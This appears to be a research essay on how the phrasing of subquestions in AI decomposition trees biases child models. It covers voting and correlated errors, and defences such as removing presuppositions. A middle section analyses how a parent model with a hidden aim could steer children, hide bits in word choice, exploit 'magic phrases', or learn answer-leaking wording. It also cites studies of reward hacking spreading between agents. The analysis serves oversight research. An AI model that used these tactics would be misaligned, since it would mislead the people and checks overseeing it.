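The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose accuracy is 80% with no bias at any step. It falls to 78% with a biased choice of subquestions, to 73% when biased wording is added, and to 71% when the recomposer is also given the suggestion. Of the 9 points lost, 2 come from the choice of subquestions, 5 from the wording and 2 from the recomposer.

Xiao and Yu used the same method to split up the effect of a dead-end search record on Qwen3-Next. They attributed 13 points to the record's length and 63.5 points to the dead end itself.

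This method divides the loss cleanly only if each route does the same damage whatever the others are doing. Suppose the full set of eight conditions gave these accuracies:

| Choice of subquestions | Wording | Recomposer never sees the suggestion | Recomposer sees the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 80% | 74% |
| Clean | Biased | 75% | 73% |
| Biased | Clean | 78% | 72% |
| Biased | Biased | 73% | 71% |

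This table includes all four steps described above (80%, 78%, 73%, 71%). But if the experimenter had biased the recomposer before the wording, accuracy would have gone from 80% to 78%, then 72%, then 71%. The recomposer would then account for 6 points of the drop and the wording for only 1, although the start and end points are the same.

The order in which the experimenter adds the two biases matters here because the two routes mostly spoil the same answers. If the recomposer is going to pick the suggested choice anyway, a loaded subquestion that misleads the child makes no difference. Any answer that either bias would have spoiled alone is attributed to whichever was added first. The routes can also reinforce each other. A recomposer might follow the suggestion only when at least one child appears to support it, and biased wording would then do more harm with a biased recomposer than with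 a clean one.

One solution is to average each route's contribution over every possible order, which economists call its Shapley value. In this example, wording lowers the score by 5 points in the three orders where it comes before the recomposer and by 1 point in the other three, so its average is 3. The recomposer's average is 4 and the choice of subquestions always lowers the score by 2, so the total is again 9. Averaging divides the loss fairly among the routes, but it may not give the most useful figure. A developer whose recomposer never sees the suggestion needs to know that biased wording lowers the score by 5 points. The average of 3 doesn't describe that system or one with a biased recomposer.

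Measuring such differences takes many questions. With 1,200 questions in each condition, as in the 2023 study, the margin of error on the difference between two independent accuracies near 80% is about 3 points. Using the same questions in every condition would narrow that margin, but detecting a 1-point effect would probably still take more questions.

The interaction might also lead a developer who tried each remedy separately to reject both. The fully biased system is 71% accurate. Neutral wording would raise that to 72%, hiding the suggestion from the recomposer would raise it to 73%, and doing both would raise it to 78%.

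## Do more answerers or more levels remove the harm of a badly worded question?

A developer who can't trust the wording of every subquestion could give each one to several children and take the majority answer, or add levels so that no single answer matters much. Voting removes many errors, but it can't correct an error caused by wording that misleads most of the children. Adding levels may increase the number of children misled by bad wording.

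### Voting on one wording

In a more favourable version of the earlier invented example, the parent words only 5% of its questions badly. A child still errs 5% of the time on a well-worded question and 80% of the time on a badly worded one, so a single child errs 8.75% of the time overall.

If three children erred independently at that rate, at least two of them would be wrong 2.2% of the time. But if all three receive the same wording, their majority is wrong on 0.7% of well-worded questions and 90% of badly worded ones, or 5.2% of questions overall. The table shows how often larger votes go wrong.

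| Voters | Same wording for all | Separately written wording for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| Very many | 5% | close to 0 |

With a single wording, the result gets slightly worse beyond five voters. Five voters already remove nearly all errors on the well-worded questions, so adding more mostly removes the lucky cases in which a majority answered a badly worded question correctly. A very large vote gets every well-worded question right and every badly worded one wrong.

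The last column assumes that each writer has a separate 5% chance of wording the question badly. A parent that misread the bridge records doesn't meet this condition, because it would repeat the mistake in every version it wrote. If half of the bad wordings came from a belief that all the writers share, and the rest from their own slips, three voters with three wordings would err 3.6% of the time.

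### The general rule

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a mathematical model of systems that run several separately written programs and take the majority output. The model draws programmers at random from a large population, and θ(x) is the share of that population whose programs fail on an input x. In a decomposition tree, x is a subquestion as the parent worded it, and θ(x) is the share of children that would get it wrong.

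Once x is fixed, two answerers err independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all questions gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the example, the mean failure rate is 8.75%, so two children would fail together 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent. The variance adds another 2.7 points, so they fail together 3.4% of the time.

Independence holds only if the variance is zero, meaning that a child is equally likely to get any question wrong. A low average error rate isn't enough. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an invented population of programs that fail on average on two in 10,000 inputs. Having five programs vote reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but assuming independence would predict a factor of more than 100,000.

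They also showed that, ties aside, a very large vote fails on exactly the inputs that more than half of the population gets wrong. If there are no such inputs, voting never makes results worse on average. A wording that misleads 30% of children is therefore fairly harmless, because three voters would get that question wrong 22% of the time and a large group almost never would.

Measured error rates rarely show whether a model gets a particular question wrong more or less than half the time. In the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject about 24% of false claims when the prompt called them widely accepted. Voting would remove most of those errors if the model failed on each claim about a quarter of the time, but none if it failed every time on the same quarter of the claims. The estimation experiments described earlier, in which copies of a model shared most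 of their error on a question, suggest that the second case is often closer to the truth.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs.

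The programs were good; six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Bad wording probably did not cause the shared faults. An earlier project had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students. They did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. Separate workers therefore make some of the same mistakes even when the question is sound, and a loaded question would add to these.

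Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the voting method, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They also objected that the problem was small, the testing was inadequate and the programming was a class project.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their critics' own experiments also used students and had not tested for independence. The 64-page specification for one of those experiments fixed so much of the design that the programs could hardly differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs, which involved one of the critics and used a method close to theirs, also found that failures were not independent.

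Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A majority of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for one program. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed on about one in a million.

An earlier experiment by the critics comes closer to testing separate wordings. Programmers worked from three specifications of the same task, each in a different notation. But one person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax. Three rephrasings of a question by the same parent have much the same limitation.

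*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents. Agents using 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Programs by different agents often failed on the same inputs. Most of the shared failures occurred because agents computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. An ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles caused a smaller group of failures.

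Voting helped here too, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. But at least one trio in twenty failed exactly 419 times, so voting seems to have removed most of the individual mistakes and left a shared one.

### Using different models as voters

A parent could give the same question to different models, hoping they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistake, using the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

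Some of that agreement arises because almost all models tend to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in tests of 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. They measured the similarity of two models' writing by how much one model's text helped to compress the other's, and this predicted shared errors better than similarity of meaning did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the highest possible, pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and pairs with the least similar writing scored 0.086. Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve the excess agreement on wrong answers, but some would remain.

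High confidence also doesn't show that a shared answer is right. In a small exploratory comparison on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

These were ordinary benchmark questions, so the results don't show how much a mixed vote would reduce the effect of loaded wording. The reduction probably depends on the wording. Adding "right?" made some of the models in Parikh's test agree more and others less, so a mixed group might partly cancel its effect. But every model that Seo and colleagues tested did worse after a wrong suggestion, so a vote among those models would keep much of the error.

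Treating such answers as independent can make a conclusion look far safer than it is. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincide. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI agents researching the safety of their successors would produce correlated findings because they would share weights and training data. Anyone who combined the findings without allowing for this could declare a dangerous system safe even if every finding was correct. Splitting the research into easier subtasks might not help, because they think existing oversight methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

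### Voting at every step

The million-step system built by Meyerson and colleagues votes at every step, and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of any other. If a child is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With the system's lead of three and the invented rates from before, the vote would get a well-worded question wrong about once in 7,000 times. On a badly worded one, where each answer has only a 20% chance of being right, the wrong answer would win 98.5% of the time. A longer lead would make errors rarer on well-worded questions but even more likely on badly worded ones.

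The method therefore needs steps on which no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Meyerson and colleagues could design such steps because they already had a winning strategy. A parent that writes its subquestions as it goes has no guarantee that each one meets this condition, and in a long chain of dependent steps, one that doesn't can ruin the result.

The number of votes needed to reach a decision would not reveal the bad wording either. On the same assumptions, a well-worded question takes 3.3 votes on average, a badly worded one takes 4.8, and one on which the children are evenly split takes 9. Needing many votes is a sign that the children find the question hard, but when the wording misleads most of them, they reach a fairly quick and confident decision.

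Questions with many possible answers complicate the count. Suppose 20% of children reply that the bridge repair held, while the other 80% are evenly divided among five causes of its failure. "It held" would be the most common answer, at 20% to 16% for each cause, and would win a large enough vote. But a parent that reads the replies instead of counting them would see that four in five children agree the repair failed.

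One response is to vote on the subquestions as well. In a preliminary system for multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had some calls propose ways to split a problem, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces. Such a vote could reject a bad split that one call made by chance, but probably not a mistake that all the calls had picked up from the same records. Multiplication is a weak test of this because its subquestions are hard to word badly.

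### What more levels do

Suppose every node writes four subquestions and the tree has four levels below the root, giving 256 leaves. A bad subquestion written at the root has 64 leaves beneath it. One written a level lower has 16, and one written for a leaf affects only that leaf. Answers from the root's other three branches can't outvote the bad branch's answer, because they are answers to different questions.

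Nodes may drop a false premise when they write new subquestions. If each rewriting keeps it with probability 0.8, it survives all three rewritings on the way to a given leaf 51% of the time. On average, about 33 of the 64 leaves would receive it. If the rewritings keep or drop it independently, the chance that it reaches no leaf is 0.2%.

Every level also adds new mistakes. Suppose that nodes pass on an inherited false premise 80% of the time and word 5% of their other questions badly. The share of bad questions then rises from 5% at the first level to 8.8% at the second, 11.7% at the third and 13.9% at the leaves. A leaf would err 15% of the time, compared with 8.75% for a child directly below the root. In a very deep tree, the share of bad questions would level off at about 21%.

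These figures leave out the main reason for splitting a question, which is that smaller questions are easier. If further splitting made children much more accurate on well-worded questions, or much better at noticing a false premise, a deeper tree could still do better overall.

A premise can also remain after its words are gone, as in the earlier question about the depth of the scour. The definition in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) covers this case, because it counts an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its message relies on the falsehood, but not if it merely repeats the words.

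### Evidence from chains of model calls

The survival rate of 0.8 is invented, and the closest measurements come from chains in which models pass on documents or answers instead of subquestions. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) points out that a false claim in such chains can grow stronger or weaker, and that a later agent may correct it.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false statements through four agents working in sequence. A statement that began as a checkable raw fact ended as part of an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect the falsehoods fell by 21.1 percentage points over the four stages, and 23.7% of them escaped detection. Checking at every handoff instead of only at the end, with the same tools, cut the share that survived by 42.2 points. It also made the final text less coherent, mainly because the checks often removed a false statement without replacing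 it with a correct one.

Rewriting can create a false premise. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models rewrite their own text repeatedly and tracked how certain it sounded. In one collection, the texts were still gaining unwarranted certainty after five rounds, while unwarranted loss of certainty stayed flat. In some other cases, the distortion levelled off. In a tree, "the repair may have failed" could become "the repair failed" and then "why did the repair fail?" without any new evidence.

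*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs from working agent systems back to their origins and found a median of five recorded steps between the first error and its first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one system, 20% of the failures began when the manager gave its group the wrong task. In another, 90% of the failed runs contained unused evidence against the mistake. The study covered only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch such mistakes in time.

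## What could a parent with a hidden aim achieve through phrasing alone?

A parent that secretly wants the council to buy a new bridge can look for the wording that best serves that aim. How much it gains depends on whether the child shares the aim. An unwitting child tries to answer honestly, so the parent can sway it only as far as its answers depend on wording. A cooperating child can read a message in the parent's choice among equivalent phrasings.

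### The unwitting child

Suppose the parent has ten acceptable ways to ask about the condition of the pier, and the child reports serious damage between 40% and 60% of the time, depending on the wording. (These numbers are invented.) A parent that picks a wording at random gets a report of serious damage 50% of the time. A parent with a hidden aim of getting that report can raise this to at most 60%, if it can predict which wording works best. If the child's answers didn't depend on the wording, the parent would gain nothing.

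A ten-point slant has a larger effect when the parent repeats it across many subquestions. If the parent asks 25 children about 25 parts of the bridge, its phrasing might raise each child's chance of reporting damage from 50% under random wording to 60%. If the children answer independently, the chance that a majority report damage then rises from 50% to 85%.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares accidental and deliberate effects in social science, where researchers often have language models label texts, such as party manifestos, and then test a hypothesis on the labels. The study used 18 models on 37 labelling tasks, with five or seven reasonable prompts per task, and checked 2,361 hypotheses against results from human labels. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in how often a well-meaning researcher would reach a wrong conclusion. Yet someone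 free to pick among the same models and prompts could support almost any conclusion. A parent with an aim might therefore gain a lot from phrasing even if its average effect is close to zero.

The study also found that wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. A slanted question should likewise have the most effect when the evidence about the bridge is evenly balanced. But these results overstate what phrasing could do alone, because the manipulator could also choose the model and try every combination before settling on one. A parent has to predict which wording will work, and Parikh's tests suggest that this is hard, since the same tag question pushed different models in opposite directions. Prediction may be easier for a parent whose child is a copy of itself.

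### The cooperating child

If a question has ten places where any of three words would do, the parent can write it in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. The most information that its choice can carry is the logarithm of that number:

log₂(3¹⁰) = 10 × log₂ 3 ≈ 15.8 bits.

A parent could use a single bit to tell the child whether to report the pier as sound. Sixteen bits would be enough to pick out one of tens of thousands of instructions the two had somehow agreed on.

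A parent whose questions must look ordinary can send less information through its wording. If it would normally use one of the three words 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, it has to keep to those frequencies. The limit for each place is then the entropy of the choice, which is the average of log₂(1/p) weighted by each word's probability p. Here that is 0.92 bits per place, or about 9 bits in all. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) derives the same kind of limit for messages hidden in text that is statistically indistinguishable from a model's normal output.

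The parent and child also need a shared code. A child in a fresh context has had no chance to agree on one, so the code would have to come from training, or from two copies of a model independently arriving at the same one. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did so less well as the text became more complex.

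The same paper helps explain why we can infer little about an unwitting child from the 16-bit figure. Anwar and colleagues measure hidden content by how much more it helps a reader who knows the code than a reader of similar ability who doesn't. Suppose a message raises the first reader's accuracy on a task from 50% to 90%, and the second reader's from 50% to 55%. The gains are 40 and 5 points, so the hidden content is worth 35 points. An unwitting child is in the second reader's position, so it can't use the hidden bits even if all 16 are in its question.

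Wording can also strongly influence an unwitting child while carrying almost no information. Choosing between "Did the repair hold or fail, and why?" and "Why did the repair fail?" takes one bit, but in the invented example used earlier, the second wording raises the child's error rate from 5% to 80%. A search for hidden messages would find nothing, because the wording would affect similar readers about equally whether or not they had a code.

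### Three ways to defeat an overseer

Alongside his complexity argument for security amplification, Christiano described three kinds of input that might defeat an otherwise sensible overseer. He gave reasons to hope that splitting the input would make each kind harder to exploit, but he assumed that the attacker was an outsider and the workers were honest, which isn't the case when a parent has a hidden aim.

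A magic phrase makes an agent fail as soon as it reads the words, or even thinks of them. Christiano's invented example is "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, no worker has to read the whole sentence. One handles a pointer to a list of words, and others who have each seen a single word answer questions about it. The workers can also vary their own phrasing at random. An outsider then has to engineer a situation in which the workers come up with the phrase themselves, which should be harder than simply sending it. (Nothing would help if the phrase were as common as "one more".)

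A hostile parent can write a magic phrase, one that makes the child misbehave, into the subquestion. Random rephrasing protects the child only if the parent is willing to do it, although an honest child would still rephrase what it sends to the grandchildren. The parent is limited mostly by not knowing which phrases work. Christiano assumed that the agent doesn't know its own magic phrases, and a parent that is a copy of the child wouldn't know them either.

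The second kind of input is an unreasonably compelling argument, which convinces the overseer without giving it good reasons. Christiano was mainly worried about arguments from minds more capable than ours. Splitting lets workers judge one step at a time, with questions like "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?", and then review the record of those judgments. Splitting would stop helping against an argument that survived every level of review. Such arguments might exist, but Christiano wasn't sure they should be called unreasonable.

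This defence still partly works against a hostile parent. The parent can describe the premises in loaded terms, but an honest child may still notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. The parent would have a better chance of getting a bad argument through by leaving out the weak step, but that means choosing different subquestions rather than wording them differently.

The third kind is an appeal to a broken intuition. People make some judgments quickly and can't break them down or explain them. If one of these is unreliable, an attacker can try to make a decision depend on it. Christiano's example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about torture and gives an irrational answer. He hoped workers could change the argument around the intuition and test whether the judgment held up.

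A hostile parent gains the most when a subquestion calls for quick, intuitive judgment. Subquestions often do, and they are short and arrive without their background. Asking again from another angle might expose a mistaken judgment, but the parent decides whether to ask again. The wording effects that researchers have measured look like mild cases of faulty intuition. In Parikh's test, nearly every model became more likely to call Luna the better name after the user claimed to have settled on it, though the user's choice is no reason to prefer the name.

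Christiano expected security amplification to remove weaknesses that a model inherits from the human it imitates, but not those that training introduces. He wrote that it could not directly protect an overseer from the agent that the overseer is training, and he did not offer it as a defence against a parent with a hidden aim.

### How an honest tree could acquire an aim

In 2022 David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, considered how part of a tree might turn against the rest. He discussed HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised tree in which every node is a copy of one carefully chosen person who can send questions to further copies. Udell called a question adversarial if it would change a node's goals so much that the node stopped answering in good faith. The tree would then contain a node with a hidden aim, even though every copy started out honest.

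Udell described three sources of such questions: persuasive ideology, credible threats (such as a valid proof that someone will torture copies of the reader who don't comply), and text that no human would think of but that a powerful search might turn up. He considered the problem tractable. Developers could choose a level-headed person, forbid dangerous searches, keep messages short and have nodes inspect one another's work. With these precautions, the tree would need more resources to run and would have to refuse some questions.

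Short messages help because it is much harder to win someone over to a worldview in 280 characters than in a book. But one reader replied that the first message only has to prompt its recipient to ask questions that continue the conversion. This is a serious objection to judging subquestions one at a time, because each question in such a series could look harmless.

The same reader argued that a tree can have hidden aims even when nothing has gone wrong. If it imitates its human faithfully, it will manipulate people or withhold answers wherever that human would, given the tree's resources. Suppose the person knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. If somebody asks for the capital of France, the person will reply "42", and so will the tree. If a rule forbids that answer, the person will probably try to convey it in whatever way is still allowed,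 possibly through the choice of phrasing. Udell answered that a meek research assistant, which works on whatever question it receives, would be good enough for a first system. The reader had seen no argument that imitating a human would produce such an assistant.

Another reader suggested that a rival might search for an innocent-looking message that leads a node inside the tree to write an adversarial question itself. Udell had not expected the tree to withstand such an attack.

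A third reader suggested a different comparison. An adversarial example is an input, often a strange one, that makes a model fail. These inputs are almost impossible to eliminate but rarely turn up unless someone searches for them. Self-reinforcing patterns are more worrying because they need no attacker. If one node departs slightly from the pattern, the next node's ordinary behaviour restores it. These patterns would look like exaggerated versions of normal human behaviour, and changing the system's settings is more likely to remove them. Udell agreed that this comparison was better.

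A loaded premise may survive in a decomposition tree without anyone protecting it. Suppose one child softens "Why did the repair fail?" to "Did the repair fail?", but its own children tend to write about "the failure" again. A parent with a hidden aim would only have to start this pattern, and an honest parent could start it by mistake. Models' text tends to gain unwarranted certainty as they rewrite it, which is weak evidence that such patterns exist but doesn't show that the patterns return after a correction.

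### Steering that nobody intended

A parent can also learn to steer a child's answers without planning to. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the tree's final answer, training favors any phrasing that makes the child more likely to give the rewarded answer, whether it clarifies the question or gives the answer away.

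Training can favour wording that steers the child even if the reward is accurate. If a parent's guesses are right 80% of the time, and its child is right 70% of the time when the question is neutral, wording that makes the child always repeat the parent's guess raises the score from 70% to 80%. Training will favour that wording, and the child will no longer provide any check on the parent. If the graders are biased towards reports that recommend a new bridge, training will also favour wording that elicits those reports, even when the repair held.

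Developers do train systems this way. In *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025), a model that delegates to workers earns rewards mainly for accurate final answers and for organising the work so that more of it can run in parallel. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes existing research agents in which a single reward for the final answer is used to train every step, including the search queries, and proposes separate rewards for the planner and the answerer.

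The closest evidence of unintended steering comes from *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model, the refiner, to rewrite mathematics problems for other models, the solvers, whose weights stayed fixed. The refiner earned a reward when the solver answered correctly. It lost some of that reward if the rewritten question made the right answer much easier to predict than the original had, which suggested that the refiner had put the answer in the question. Without this penalty, accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and later declined. Three solvers finished 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with the penalty on two sets of problems.

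The refiner was given only the original problem, so it had to work out any answer that it leaked. A solver that repeats a leaked answer therefore repeats the refiner's mistakes. Helpful rewriting can also pass on mistakes, to a lesser degree. In one example, the refiner turned "the sum of all of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200" into a series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and rises in steps of 3. The rewrite is correct, but the refiner had already solved part of the problem. If it had started the series at 105, the solver would have had no way to detect the error.

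Other researchers have had to guard against the same behaviour. In *GPS*, Batorski and Swoboda (2025) trained a model to write a separate prompt for each problem, and they considered it natural that such a model would learn to put the answer in the prompt. They used a second model to look for leaked answers and deducted a point when it found one. In another version, they sometimes tested a prompt on different problems from the same task, where a leaked answer would be useless.

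In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) used an evolutionary search to improve guidelines for writing prompts. A model given the correct answer wrote prompts following each guideline, and another model had to solve the problem from the prompt alone. To stop the guidelines from exposing the answer, the researchers discarded prompts that copied too much of it or announced it.

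These experiments rewarded correct answers, and the researchers were guarding against fairly blatant leaks. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have shown such training producing leading or presupposing questions in a decomposition tree, or a model deliberately steering its children through phrasing alone.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that habits learned in training can pass from parent to child in plain language. They trained coding models until the models learned to cheat the tests that graded them, then had two of these models write plans for coders without that training. Coders given the first planner's plans cheated on 0.2% to 41% of problems, depending on the coder and how much feedback it received, while those with an ordinary planner almost never cheated. Because the plans were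 instructions, these results don't show what subtle wording alone could do. The second planner sometimes disguised the cheat as a normal step, and its coders cheated on at most 6% of problems. But it also favoured a different cheat, so the lower rate doesn't show that disguise was less effective.

### Is phrasing a likely way to steer?

Anyone with access to the log can read the subquestions, which is a real obstacle to crude steering. Most of the reviewing models that Hu and colleagues tested caught most of the cheating, though they also rejected some genuine solutions. Subtle wording is harder to catch. Richter and colleagues measured leaks by counting how much of the answer's text reappeared in the prompt, and they acknowledge that this misses a rephrased answer. It would also miss a question that merely narrows the options. Zhou and colleagues' test doesn't depend on copied text, but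 it requires a known right answer and misses any influence below its threshold.

An auditor could instead compare how children respond to the parent's wording and to a neutral one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in how often children give a particular answer, the auditor would need nearly 400 answers to each version. That is practical for a few important questions, but not for every question in a large tree.

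Children may also reject a false premise, as the best recent models usually do. The rejection stays in the log, but it goes back to the parent, which can ignore it or reword the question. A child has no false premise to reject when the question's assumptions are true and only its emphasis is slanted.

The strongest reason to doubt that a parent with a hidden aim would rely on phrasing is that it has easier options. It writes the combined answer, so it can misreport what the children found, or it can ask only about the bridge's faults. Phrasing becomes more attractive if someone compares the parent's report with the children's replies. A parent that slants its wording can still quote a child accurately, because the child did say that the repair had failed. Training could also encourage slanted wording without any planning by the parent, because such wording can still earn a reward if developers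 penalise misreported answers but don't check how subquestions are worded.

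## What reduces the influence of wording, and what does it cost?

A developer can edit a subquestion before the child sees it, help the child notice a bad one, train the child to react less to phrasing, or have a second model raise objections. Researchers have tried most of these, though rarely inside a decomposition tree. An honest parent will cooperate with any of them, but a parent with a hidden aim can undermine any that it controls.

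### Removing presuppositions

Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, had language models judge whether documents support a claim. Their method has three steps, which they illustrate with the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928:

1. A model splits the claim into questions, such as "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?"
2. The model rewrites each question to remove its presuppositions. This one becomes a chain that asks whether there was an Oscar in 1928, then whether a Bollywood film won it, and then which film that was.
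3. A reasoning model receives the claim, the documents and all the questions, and decides whether the documents support the claim.

The first Oscars ceremony took place in 1929, so the chain stops at its first question. In the bridge example, "Why did the 2019 repair fail?" would become "Was there a repair in 2019?", "If so, did it fail?" and "If it failed, why?"

Most of the benefit came from splitting the claim, which gained 3.0 points on average across the nine combinations of prompt and test set in the main results. Removing presuppositions from the questions gained another 0.25 points. On BioNLI, a collection of biomedical claims, one reasoning model with one prompt scored 72.3% without questions, 76.7% with ordinary questions and 77.7% with the rewritten ones. On WiCE, a collection of claims from Wikipedia, the same model and prompt scored 73.4% without questions and 78.2% with ordinary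 questions, but only 76.4% with the rewritten ones.

A second model, o4-mini, gained more from the extra step on a sample of 300 biomedical claims (1.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the prompt). With one prompt, ordinary questions lowered its accuracy from 74.3% to 71.8%, and removing their presuppositions raised it to 74.7%. This is consistent with the presuppositions having misled the model, but the recovery was only eight or nine claims.

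In these tests a single reasoner saw the claim, the documents and every question, and two of the three prompts told it to ignore irrelevant questions. A child in a fresh context has none of these protections. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also tested a setup closer to a decomposition tree, adding a step that answered the questions before the reasoner judged the claim. This step lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.2 points, possibly because wrong answers misled the reasoner. Removing presuppositions still raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points.

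They did not check by hand whether the presuppositions were gone, and one of their own examples shows that some remained. In that example, about furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys release the enzyme renin, three questions became twelve. One of the twelve was "Is there a reduction in furosemide-stimulated renin release?", but another was "What is the cause of the reduction in furosemide-stimulated renin release?", which still presupposes one. A third was "If yes, what is reflected in them?", which a child could not interpret without the other questions. A tree would have to run such a chain in order and insert each answer into the next question, which takes longer and makes each inserted answer a new presupposition.

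### Letting the child check the premise

A child could instead receive the question unchanged, with permission to reject what it presupposes. Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to accept presuppositions that are true. They gave Gemini 3 Flash single presuppositions from questions about cancer and asked whether each was true. It correctly rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Web search didn't help (36 accepted), and reasoning before answering lowered the number to 25. On a collection of simpler facts about well-known people and things, the model judged 92% of false presuppositions and 74% of true ones correctly. The open-weight models accepted at most 46% of the true presuppositions in either collection.

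If 13% of questions contain a false presupposition, the share Wang and colleagues found in chatbot logs, only about one in six objections from a checker with Gemini's error rates on cancer would be correct. With Gemini's error rates on simpler facts, about one in three would be correct.

These errors carry over into the answers. When Gemini answered the cancer questions directly, without documents, it fully corrected 29% of the false presuppositions and answered every sound question normally. When it first had to decide whether the question contained a false assumption, it fully corrected 92%, but gave a fully normal answer to only 5% of the sound questions. If 13% of questions contain false presuppositions, direct answering scores about 4.6 on the study's five-point scale and the check scores about 1.7. The check would score higher only if at least roughly 60% of questions contained them.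 With web search added to the check, Gemini hardly objected to anything and did no better than when it answered directly.

A prompt tuned on both kinds of question offered a better compromise. It fully corrected 50% of the false presuppositions and still gave a normal answer to 96% of the sound questions. Its weighted score is about the same as that of answering directly, so it would suit a tree in which missing a false premise is more harmful than objecting needlessly.

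Finding presuppositions is easier than judging whether they hold. Han, Park and Lee (2023), in *PreWoMe*, judged that 391 of 395 presuppositions extracted by GPT-4 were assumptions of the question, but the model recognised only 74.9% of normal questions as normal. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to checkers that reject whatever they can't confirm. A child with no records can't confirm anything about a pier at Mill Lane, so it might object to every question about it. It would probably be better to let the child answer conditionally, as in "I can't tell whether the repair failed, but if it did, scour is a likely cause." The parent then gets a usable answer that still states the assumption.

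Bhalla and Gligorić tested a method in which the model, before answering, states what the user's wording suggests, considers what it would say if the wording suggested the opposite, and then works out its own view. The model gets ten worked examples of this. With this method, the child doesn't have to determine whether the premise is true. On contested yes/no questions with strongly worded pushes, Claude Opus 4.6 without the method agreed about 25 times as often when pushed towards yes as when pushed away from it (a score of 1.40). The method cut the score to 0.02, which means the wording had almost no effect. Simply telling models not to be sycophantic worked less reliably and made some of them worse.

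The method did not work for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to move against the push, and with the method its average score went from −0.06 to about −0.23. The questions had no correct answers, so a score near zero shows only that the wording had stopped affecting the answers.

All of these checks help an honest parent, which can use the objections to correct its mistakes. They are much less effective against a parent with an aim, which can ignore the objections. If five in six objections are wrong, it can even justify discarding the sixth. To guard against such a parent, the developer would also have to send the objections to someone else.

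### Rewriting by a node that doesn't know the parent's view

A developer could pass every subquestion through a node that receives neither the parent's reasoning nor the user's request, and have it rewrite the subquestion in neutral words without changing what information is requested. This node can delete "didn't" and "right?", replace "patch" with "repair", and change "Why did it fail?" to "Did it hold or fail, and why?" These edits don't require any information about what happened to the pier.

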